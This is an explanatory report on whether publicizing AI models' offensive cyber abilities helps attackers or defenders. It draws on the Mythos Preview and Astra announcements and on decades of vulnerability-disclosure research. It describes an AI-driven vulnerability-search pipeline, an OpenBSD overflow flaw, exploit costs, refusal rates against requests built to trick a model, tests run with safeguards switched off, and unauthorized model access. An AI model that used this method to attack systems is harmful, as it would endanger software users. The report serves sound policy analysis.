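# Whether publicizing an AI system's offensive cyber abilities helps attackers or defenders more

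## What do AI developers make public about cyber abilities, and who acts on it?

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks. The companies that build these models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish a good deal about these abilities, as do government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A capability announcement is any public statement, with or without evidence, that an AI system can find flaws, write attack code or carry out attacks. Attackers and defenders both read these announcements, and people disagree about which side benefits more.

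A vulnerability is an error in software that an attacker can use to make a program do something forbidden, such as hand over a password file. An exploit is the code or procedure for doing this. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and an attacker needs both. A patch is the software maker's corrected code, which protects a system only after the people running it install the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or uses it. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue. A system card is an AI developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

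### Six kinds of publication

Publications about cyber ability differ enormously in how much they let a reader do. Roughly in ascending order:

1. A bare claim. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the top level of its cyber risk scale for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Readers learned that such an ability might exist and who had it, and nothing about how to get it.
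2. A benchmark score. Models' success at capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden text, rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). A score adds a rate of progress, which matters to anyone planning a budget.
3. An account of a test, with its set-up, costs and failures. A reader with a comparable model can repeat the method.
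4. A named flaw. This is flaw disclosure, the publication of a particular weakness in a particular product. An administrator can now look for the patch, and an attacker for machines that lack it.
5. A working exploit, which spares the attacker the hardest part of the job for that one flaw.
6. A report of real misuse. Anthropic published one in autumn 2025, about an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one run almost entirely by AI.

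The last item, the misuse report, fits the ordering least well. It proves that a method works against real targets, but with the technical detail left out, an attacker may learn less from it than from a careful account of a test. Defenders can also learn from it what an intrusion looks like.

### The Mythos announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview included every kind of publication on that list except a report of misuse, so it is a good example to examine closely.

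The broadest claim came from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's technical post. They wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. They also wrote that engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one in the morning. Outsiders could check little of this when the post came out. Two weeks later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

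Mythos Preview turned a set of bugs in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, did so twice in several hundred attempts. This comparison should be discounted somewhat because the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally confines a hijacked web page. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs, both since patched, according to the system card that Anthropic published alongside the post. With those two removed, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce an old flaw in open-source code from a rough description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI later checked the claims against about fifteen benchmarks and agreed that exploit writing had taken a major step forward.

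Carlini and colleagues also described their search method, which is probably the most reusable part of the post. They placed a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To spread the effort, they first had the model rank each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned separate copies to different files, starting with the highest-ranked. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The method doesn't depend on Mythos, so anyone with another capable model can copy it. The team urged defenders to start at once with models already on sale.

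The system card reported failures as well as successes. In outside tests, an early version of the model got all the way through a simulated company network that nobody was defending, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not finish a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. Those two failures may be more useful to defenders than the success, because they point to protections that still held.

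The team also described three specific flaws, all of which had patches by the time of the post. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's code for handling acknowledgements of network traffic. The code checked the end of an acknowledged range of bytes but not its start. A start value about two billion positions away from the real traffic made a calculation overflow, so two contradictory conditions both came out true and the machine crashed. The second was a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a library that most large video services depend on, which the team thought would be hard to exploit. The most serious was CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running its file-sharing service.

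For a few flaws, Anthropic went further and published walkthroughs of the exploits. Two of these concerned Linux bugs that had been patched more than a year earlier, and the attacks required a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. The team argued that these walkthroughs therefore added no risk. It also reported that one exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day to produce, while the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The same safety argument does not apply to the FreeBSD walkthrough. The model discovered that flaw, and Anthropic staff had been using the model only since 24 February, so the patch was at most six weeks old. Many administrators take longer than that to install a patch.

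### What Anthropic held back

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched on 7 April, and Carlini and colleagues gave no details of them. They withheld every browser exploit and did not name the cloud software in which the model had found a way for a customer's virtual machine to overwrite its host's memory. They printed hashes instead, which are short strings computed from documents. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but anyone who later receives the document can confirm that it matches. The team promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the software's maker. They conceded that a hash proves only that they have a file, so the files could in principle be empty.

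This kind of withholding is only partial. Attackers could still learn from the post that every major browser had exploitable, unpatched holes and that widely used cryptography libraries had serious weaknesses. That narrows their search only slightly, since skilled attackers presumably assumed this already.

Anthropic also held back the model. It had never before published a system card without putting the model on general sale, and according to the card, the company's own safety policy did not require the restriction. The main reason for it was the model's ability to develop exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's skill at building attack components from flaws and joining them into complete attacks.

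Anthropic instead gave access through a restricted programme, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model for defensive work, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. Its software monitored for misuse but did not block partners' requests, because defenders testing a flaw make much the same requests as attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the original 50 or so organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, when the company added about 150 more organisations. In October it began moving members into a broader scheme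 with three tiers of access.

### The announcements since September

OpenAI settled the doubt it had raised in August within a month. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, declared that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. A model is Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels, in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human intervention; or
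- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risk from a model rated High for cyber abilities before releasing it. A Critical rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public exploit-writing benchmark. Because that benchmark might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was still reporting to the maintainers when it published. Experts also watched the model break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, but OpenAI named neither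 product. OpenAI's account gives far less detail than the Mythos post, so attackers have less to copy and everyone else has less to check.

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach to access from Anthropic's. Two days later, it released GPT-6 Astra broadly, relying on refusals and monitoring to block access to dangerous functions and reserving advanced security work for approved users, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that in the same week Google gave a security model to selected defenders and Anthropic launched one new system under two names with different safeguards.

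On 5 November OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber, released at first to a small number of approved customers. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model had written working exploits for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier model, and had found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox.

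Evidence from outside the companies arrived in December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network attack in every completed run. AISI had built harder simulations after Mythos Preview became the first model, in April, to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network in the hardest simulation has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what someone who had removed them could do. An ordinary customer would meet more resistance.

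### Who reads them, and what each could change

Criminals could take up AI tools sooner, or pick up a search method and run it on whatever model they can get. State attackers already have skilled staff and often a private stock of zero-days. They might pay for a model of their own, try to steal one, or use a zero-day quickly before an AI system finds it and the software's maker fixes it.

Software makers are the only readers who can remove a flaw at its source, by searching their own code and shipping patches faster. The hospitals, banks and councils that run the software can instead install patches faster, keep less old equipment and monitor their networks better. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was addressing these organisations when it responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest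 cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Rival developers may try to match the ability, or restrict their own releases in the same way. Officials can fund defence, demand tests or limit who gets a model. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, urged them to treat Mythos as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Ordinary people can do little beyond turning on automatic updates, though they can put pressure on everyone else as voters and investors.

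### The same model, with and without the announcement

Most people who read about a model's cyber abilities never use the model. Publicity changes what people believe, while access changes what they can do, and either can occur without the other. News of Mythos leaked before April through a database that Anthropic had left exposed, but the leak gave no one access to the model. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was from leaked knowledge of the company's habits. They reportedly did not use it for attacks. If they had, the fault would have been in Anthropic's control of access, unless the announcement had prompted them to look for the model.

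The effect of publicity is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Anthropic had trained the same model, given it to the same partners, and privately reported the same flaws to the same maintainers, but published nothing. Microsoft would have fixed the same flaws with Mythos either way, so those fixes are not a benefit of the announcement. An attack that used another company's model counts against the announcement only if the news prompted it.

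Silence would have been hard to maintain, though. Some fifty organisations would have had to keep quiet about a model whose existence had already leaked, and by August OpenAI was issuing warnings about its own model. Silence would probably have lasted months at most, so much of the question is whether attackers or defenders make better use of a few months' warning. Publicity and access also cannot be fully separated, because open-source maintainers had to hear of Glasswing before they could apply to join it. Counting attacks or patches before and after 7 April cannot isolate the effect of publicity, because the partners' access, the flaw reports and the publicity all came within a few weeks of one another.

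## What did decades of dispute over publishing software flaws establish?

### Locks, worms and mailing lists

The argument over whether to publish weaknesses is older than computers. In 1851 the American A. C. Hobbs, in London for the Great Exhibition, picked two English locks that the public believed nobody could pick. One of them, made by the Bramah firm, had been displayed for decades in a Piccadilly shop window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Some people worried that discussing this openly would teach burglars to pick locks. In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd replied that rogues already knew plenty about lock-picking and that it was the locks' owners who didn't. They wrote that people had raised the same fear about an exposure of how London milkmen adulterated their milk, and that only the customers had learned anything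 from it.

The lock-picking technique Hobbs used was not new. According to a passage in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people noticed until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". This does not show that burglaries rose, and Hobbs himself needed sixteen days to open the Bramah lock. Still, instructions can apparently sit in a reference book for years without effect until a public feat draws attention to them. An AI announcement could likewise draw attention to techniques that specialists already know.

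In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw quietly told the vendor, the company or project that makes the software. From 1988, a clearinghouse called CERT checked these reports, passed them to vendors, and published nothing until a fix was ready. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, as Schneier (2001) recounted in a computer security newsletter. Some threatened the researchers instead of fixing the flaws, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details of a flaw immediately, whether or not a fix existed. Many posted the details to a mailing list called Bugtraq, sometimes with a demonstration exploit.

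In October 2001, Culp, Microsoft's head of security response, criticized the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. Five worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, had caused billions of dollars of damage over the previous year. Culp (2001) wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that every one of them used a flaw for which somebody had published such instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. He thought the instructions did nothing for defenders, since an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works.

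Culp also reported that patches for these flaws had existed before the worms, in some cases for a year, and that few people had installed them. Waiting for a patch before publishing would therefore not have stopped the worms, so his argument only works if researchers never publish exploit code, which is what he wanted.

Schneier replied with an idea he called the window of exposure, which plots the danger from one flaw as a line over time. The line climbs as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when somebody writes an easy tool for exploiting it, and falls after the vendor releases a patch, though never to zero, because many people don't install patches. The total harm is the area under the line. Secrecy is meant to keep the line low, while disclosure is meant to shorten it by forcing the vendor to act. He thought vendors would act only if researchers published details, because a vendor can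 dismiss anything vaguer. When the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption and withheld the details for fear of prosecution, Intel called the break "theoretical", and customers had to guess whom to believe.

The two men agreed more than their tone suggests. Both wanted researchers to tell the vendor first and condemned handing out easy-to-use attack tools. They disagreed about whether vendors would fix flaws promptly without the threat of publication.

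### Ninety days

Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. In an older form, the maintainer chose the publication date. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the policy page of Google's zero-day research team (Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore set a fixed 90-day deadline.

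By July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of more than 2,100 flaws before Project Zero's deadline, and Project Zero had published 95 without a patch. One vendor had become 40% faster over seven years. These results are good, but they come from the team that set the deadline, and there is no comparison group. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports at the expense of other people's, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other fixes.

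The team argued that publishing the few unpatched flaws did little to help attackers. A typical report covers one flaw in the chain that an attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could have found another way in. The argument depends on exploits being expensive to write, so the cheap Linux exploits that Anthropic described in April 2026 weaken it.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of something much closer to a capability announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that this was meant to help companies further down the supply chain. A phone maker, for example, can ask its chip supplier about a fix that it might otherwise wait months to receive. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", reasoning that everyone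 already assumes complex software has flaws. Bruce Schneier, who had defended full disclosure in 2001, expressed "mixed feelings" about the trial (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

The trial was still running in November 2026. Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, then listed 44 open flaws that were within their deadline, 33 of them in Apple products. It listed six more that were past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The tracker records fix times but not attacks, so it can't show whether the notices helped anyone break in.

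### What happened to patches and attacks

Schneier's claim about vendors has held up fairly well. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, which hosted Bugtraq, to model how long vendors took to release each patch. Once a flaw was public, its patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. Open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones, and vendors fixed severe flaws sooner. Some of the effect may be reverse causation, since a finder who knows that a patch is nearly ready may feel freer to publish. But an effect that large probably includes some real pressure on vendors.

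The evidence on attackers is less clear. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, decoy servers that record who attacks them, to compare attacks on flaws that were secret, published without a patch, and published with one. On average, flaws published with a patch attracted the most attacks. Releasing a patch for a previously secret flaw caused a temporary spike in attacks, whereas releasing one for an already public flaw reduced them.

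The spike makes sense if attackers were learning from the patch. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so a patch is a kind of disclosure. The study's honeypots mostly catch indiscriminate attacks, though, and a spy has no reason to waste a valuable secret exploit on a random server, so the data probably understate how much attackers use secret flaws.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used intrusion-detection alerts from companies that were clients of a security provider to compare attacks on flaws that finders had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more of the companies, but the total volume was about the same. The effect was stronger in periods when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because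 attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. If that still holds, full disclosure would hurt defenders more in 2026, when AI systems are producing far more flaws for them to deal with.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2012) examined records of when each file first appeared on 11 million Windows computers. They searched these records for files that antivirus companies later identified as exploits, and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

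The study is weaker evidence that disclosure does enormous harm than it looks, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It covered only flaws that attackers already found useful, 18 in all, and could not show what would have happened if those flaws had stayed secret. Attacks before disclosure also tended to hit a few chosen targets, which 312 days of secrecy had left without a defence, so a count of attacks is a poor measure of damage.

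So publication seems to hurry vendors and attackers alike, and none of these studies measures the damage on each side of the balance.

### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

Eric Rescorla made a more radical objection in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004). Fixing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, but finding and announcing it definitely creates patching work and leads to attacks on those who patch late. If a program has so many flaws that removing a few leaves attackers with just as many opportunities, the whole effort may do more harm than good. Rescorla looked at how often people reported flaws in four operating systems as those systems aged. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant, as it would if the supply of flaws were barely shrinking.

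*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, examined OpenBSD, which is known for careful security work. They traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years to the version that introduced it, so that flaws in new code wouldn't hide progress on the old. About 62% of the flaws were already present at the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, which is evidence against Rescorla, at least for this system. But they took a long time to find, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

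The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 was in the code for nearly all of the period that study covered. A falling rate of reports may therefore mean only that people had found most of the flaws that humans could find.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models look for flaws in twelve core components of Windows, without source code or hints, and replayed every reported crash on fresh machines. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, found 51 flaws in its first million tokens (word fragments) of output per component, 22 in the second million and 43 in the third, so it didn't seem to be running out of flaws to find. Two weaker models nearly stopped finding new ones over the same span, which suggests that when a model stops finding flaws, the cause may be its own limits rather than a lack of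 remaining flaws.

### How often does somebody else find the same flaw?

Rescorla's argument depends on how often flaws are rediscovered, meaning that a second party independently finds a flaw someone already knows about. In 2017 two groups published estimates of this rate that look irreconcilable.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris searched more than 4,300 records of flaws in products such as Firefox, Chrome and Android for separate reports of the same flaw. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the estimate was 20% within 90 days.

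Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* and checked when the underlying flaws became public. Outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days. The average exploit stayed useful for almost seven years.

Both groups were probably right about the flaws they studied. Bug trackers fill up with flaws that many researchers find by examining the same popular code with the same tools, whereas an exploit collector wants flaws that nobody else will find. Both datasets are also incomplete. The bug trackers' entries came mostly from people honest enough to report what they found, so those figures don't directly measure what attackers know. The RAND study could not detect when a second attacker had found the same flaw and kept it secret.

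The gap matters for policy. Suppose a finder keeps 1,000 unpatched flaws secret for 90 days. At RAND's rate, somebody else finds fewer than 10 of them in that time, so publishing would give attackers about 990 flaws they did not have. At the Android rate, somebody else finds about 200, and keeping those secret leaves users uninformed while possibly doing nothing to stop an attack. A higher rediscovery rate therefore makes publishing less harmful, since attackers may already know about the flaws, and more beneficial, since it speeds up patches for flaws that somebody might actually use. It also counters Rescorla's argument, because it means that fixing flaws deprives attackers of some they could have found themselves.

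All this assumes that the vendor can patch faster under pressure. Where it can't, publishing sooner only adds attackers.

### Rediscovery by AI systems

The 90-day limit assumed that whoever found a flaw was probably the only one who had, according to the security researcher Himanshu Anand, cited in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Many people now think AI has made this assumption false. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers no longer need to read a report because they can ask their own model. He had previously spent years telling new colleagues that private reports were precious. Anthropic, the company behind Mythos, reports in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that rediscovery of flaws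 is rising as models improve, but it gives no rate.

The direct measurements from 2026 are less dramatic. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security firm Echo gave three models the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 potential issues that remained after checking, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. So 17% had more than one finder, which is within the range that Herr and his co-authors estimated for humans. In the Windows experiment, Kim and colleagues looked at 110 discoveries of previously unknown flaws. For 77 of these, at least one other model had already read the function containing the flaw without reporting a flaw there.

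Results look quite different when someone tells the model where to search. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten cheap models the relevant files for 95 published flaws that their company's AI system had found, and asked them to find the flaws again. The best model found 65. A smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), also supplied the files, for six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 one, and Kimi K2 none. Knowing the right file removes a lot of the work, so these tests measure what models can do with a hint more than their ability to find flaws independently. The results suggest that even naming a component could help an attacker somewhat.

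Success also varied widely from flaw to flaw, which an average rate doesn't show. In the runs where a model first wrote a briefing on the code, all ten models succeeded on 21 of the flaws in HoF-Bench, and none succeeded on 11 others. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP, which many websites use, and nine of the 11 were in C, which programmers use for operating systems and encryption libraries.

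*PROBE* (2026), a study of software bugs in general, shows the same pattern. The study ran the small model GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same code. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, and a 5% chance of finding one that none of them had. For the typical type of bug, separate runs of Luna also overlapped about six times as much with one another as with the bugs that human maintainers had fixed. An attacker and a defender who both use AI may therefore find the same bugs much more often than the old estimates for humans would predict.

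Valsorda is probably right about the flaws that any decent model finds on its first try, and secrecy gives defenders little extra time for those. It still seems to give them some extra time for most other flaws. It is hard to say how much, because these experiments gave each model a modest budget, while a determined attacker can run several models many times. In HoF-Bench, a single pass found on average only 68% of what four passes found.

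Disclosure deadlines are already getting shorter. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious ones and 45 for the rest, down from 90. CERT's limit in 2001 was also 45 days. Project Zero will cut its limit to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It has also dropped the extra 30 days it gave people to install a patch, because attackers with AI can now work out the flaw from the patch almost at once.

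Vendors persuaded Project Zero to phase the change in, and its tracker shows why they were worried. Of the 56 flaws it lists as fixed in 2026, vendors fixed 35 within 60 days and only 18 within 30 days.

Those vendors had a 90-day limit, so some could presumably have worked faster. Coordination is also getting harder. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects many more cases involving several parties at once, as AI-assisted bug finders audit the same widely used code.

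### From flaws to abilities

The old evidence applies most directly to the parts of a capability announcement that resemble flaw disclosure. An exploit walkthrough for a recently patched flaw is the sort of publication that Mitra and Ransbotham studied, and it probably leads to earlier attacks. A claim of capability without technical details should cause less of that harm, but it probably also does less to get flaws fixed. Arora and his co-authors studied vendors who each had a specific, embarrassing flaw to fix, and a general warning doesn't put the same pressure on any one vendor.

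Project Zero's one-week notice is the disclosure practice most similar to a bare claim, but it still leaves one vendor with a flaw to fix by a set date. An announcement like the one about Mythos Preview applies to every vendor at once and sets no deadline.

The biggest difference is that nobody can patch an AI system's abilities the way a vendor patches a software flaw. On Schneier's graph, the danger from a flaw falls once the patch is out. A model's developer can make it refuse dangerous requests, restrict access to it or withdraw it, but only for copies the developer controls. GLM 5.3 came out in August 2026, four months after the Mythos announcement. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and its makers cannot recall the downloaded copies. On a test with browser flaws, it built complete exploits at close to Mythos Preview's rate, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey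 of AI models in vulnerability research.

Defenders can still reduce the number of flaws available to such a model, so Rescorla's question about whether the supply ever shrinks applies here too. So does the argument about rediscovery, because if other developers will reach the same ability within months, keeping quiet about it protects people only for those months. The comparison is imperfect, since news of an ability may encourage a rival to build it, while news of a flaw doesn't add flaws to other software.

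Schneier's warnings about motive apply almost unchanged to AI. In 2001 he was already tired of security companies that published flaws to sell their own products, and he objected to exaggerated announcements. But he also thought a self-interested motive didn't make the information wrong. Other people could check a flaw by running the demonstration code, but they often can't check claims about a model that its developer keeps private.

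## Under what conditions does publicity favour defenders?

Two slogans give opposite advice about secrecy. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't secure if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. A slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, thought each was right in its own setting, and in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) he tried to work out what distinguishes those settings.

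Swire compared two effects. One is how far a disclosure tips attackers off to something they would not otherwise have seen. The other is how far it improves the defence, either by teaching people to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Each effect can be small or large, which gives four cases:

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain much |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Public domain: facts that anyone can already look up | Open source: code that outsiders inspect and improve |
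| **Attackers learn much** | Military: the route of a troopship | Information sharing: the FBI passing a lead to the CIA |

Disclosure helps defenders more than attackers in the open-source case, helps attackers more in the military case, and has little effect on either in the public domain. Information sharing is the difficult case because disclosure helps both sides a lot, and somebody has to estimate which it helps more. For example, a walkthrough of an exploit for a newly patched flaw shows administrators how urgent the patch is, but it also saves attackers a lot of work.

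A bare claim about an AI system's abilities is harder to assign to a row, and much of the disagreement over such claims is about which row they belong in. People who think attackers had already assumed the claim was true would put it in the top row, while people who think the news will prompt attackers to try something new would put it in the bottom row.

Policy makers typically say that sharing information is dangerous if it could help terrorists. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) called that answer incomplete because it leaves out what the same information would do for everyone else.

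### Why secrets about software wear out

Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but if that trespasser survives, or has friends watching, the next one walks around it. Secrecy therefore helps most when attackers strike only once, learn little from the attempt, and can't tell one another what they learned.

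Software usually meets none of the three conditions. An attacker can buy a copy of a program, try repeated attacks on it at almost no cost, and post whatever works. Swire compared this to video games, where players publish the way past every obstacle almost as soon as a game comes out. AI systems make repeated attempts even cheaper, as Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD showed.

Secrecy can keep working against repeated attacks if the attacks don't reveal the defence. Intruders can walk past a hidden camera many times, for example, without learning that it is there. So an AI developer could reasonably publicize what its model can do while saying little about how it detects misuse.

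Dave Aitel, who wrote exploits professionally, called the whole analogy worthless. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he objected that Swire used "attack" for two different activities, studying a program for flaws and breaking into somebody's machine. People who study a program usually do so on their own computer, which they can restore to any earlier state and where nobody sees them fail.

He was right about the distinction, but it mostly strengthens Swire's conclusion for software that attackers can obtain. The conclusion is weaker for web applications, which Aitel himself named as an exception because the program runs on someone else's server. An attacker who has to probe a company's server may be detected, so keeping the code secret probably delays attacks for longer.

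Swire and Aitel also argued about how hard flaws are to find. Swire compared the view of some disclosure advocates to the efficient capital markets hypothesis, under which share prices already reflect the available information. These advocates seemed to believe that if a flaw exists, somebody will find it soon. Swire doubted this because programmers kept telling him that finding flaws took expertise and hard work. Aitel suggested looking at what people charged for the work, which he put somewhere between the pay of a petrol-station attendant and that of a first-year lawyer.

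Aitel's test is useful now. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, the supply of secret flaws will become more like an efficient market, and secrecy will protect people for less time. The rediscovery experiments suggest this has happened for easy flaws but not for most others.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can inform the friendly users without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order those users to act. An army, by contrast, can check who its own people are and give them orders. Swire argued that the makers of Microsoft Outlook could not have told only "authorized service representatives" about a flaw, because thousands or millions of people would have needed to install the fix.

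Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for defenders, is an attempt to give software makers something like the army's arrangement. It can work for writing patches, because that takes only a limited number of vetted organisations. But it can't get small hospitals to install them. Somebody has to tell the hospitals, and telling that many defenders is much the same as telling attackers.

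*Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton CITP blog post replying to Swire, argues that everyone keeps secrets and that the skill is in choosing which ones to depend on. Cryptographers prefer to depend on a secret key rather than a secret method because they can easily change a key and calculate how long an enemy would need to guess it.

An AI system's cyber ability is a poor secret by this standard. Its developer can't replace it when news of it leaks, and nobody can calculate how soon another company will reach it. A private list of unpatched flaws is somewhat better, because each flaw only has to stay secret until people have installed the patch.

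Even where the right amount of disclosure is clear, the people deciding may have other reasons to disclose more or less. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), separated the motive of improving security from that of beating competitors. An AI developer may publish an impressive result because it attracts customers, and withhold the method because a rival could copy it. Either choice could happen to be good for security.

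### Attention as a hazard

Attackers can benefit from an announcement without learning a single new fact. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described how in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways in which true information can cause harm. Three of his categories apply directly to AI announcements:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Working exploit code is the obvious equivalent.
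- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards an idea or a piece of data that is already public.

Attention matters because an attacker has to search among countless ways to do harm for one that will work. Anyone who points to an especially promising one shortens the search. The response to Hobbs's lock-picking fits this explanation well, since the method was already in print. Bostrom concluded that defenders' discussions become more useful to an enemy the better they focus on the defenders' own worst weaknesses.

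Trying to suppress an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview may have had some of this effect, since companies often claim that their product is powerful but rarely refuse to sell it.

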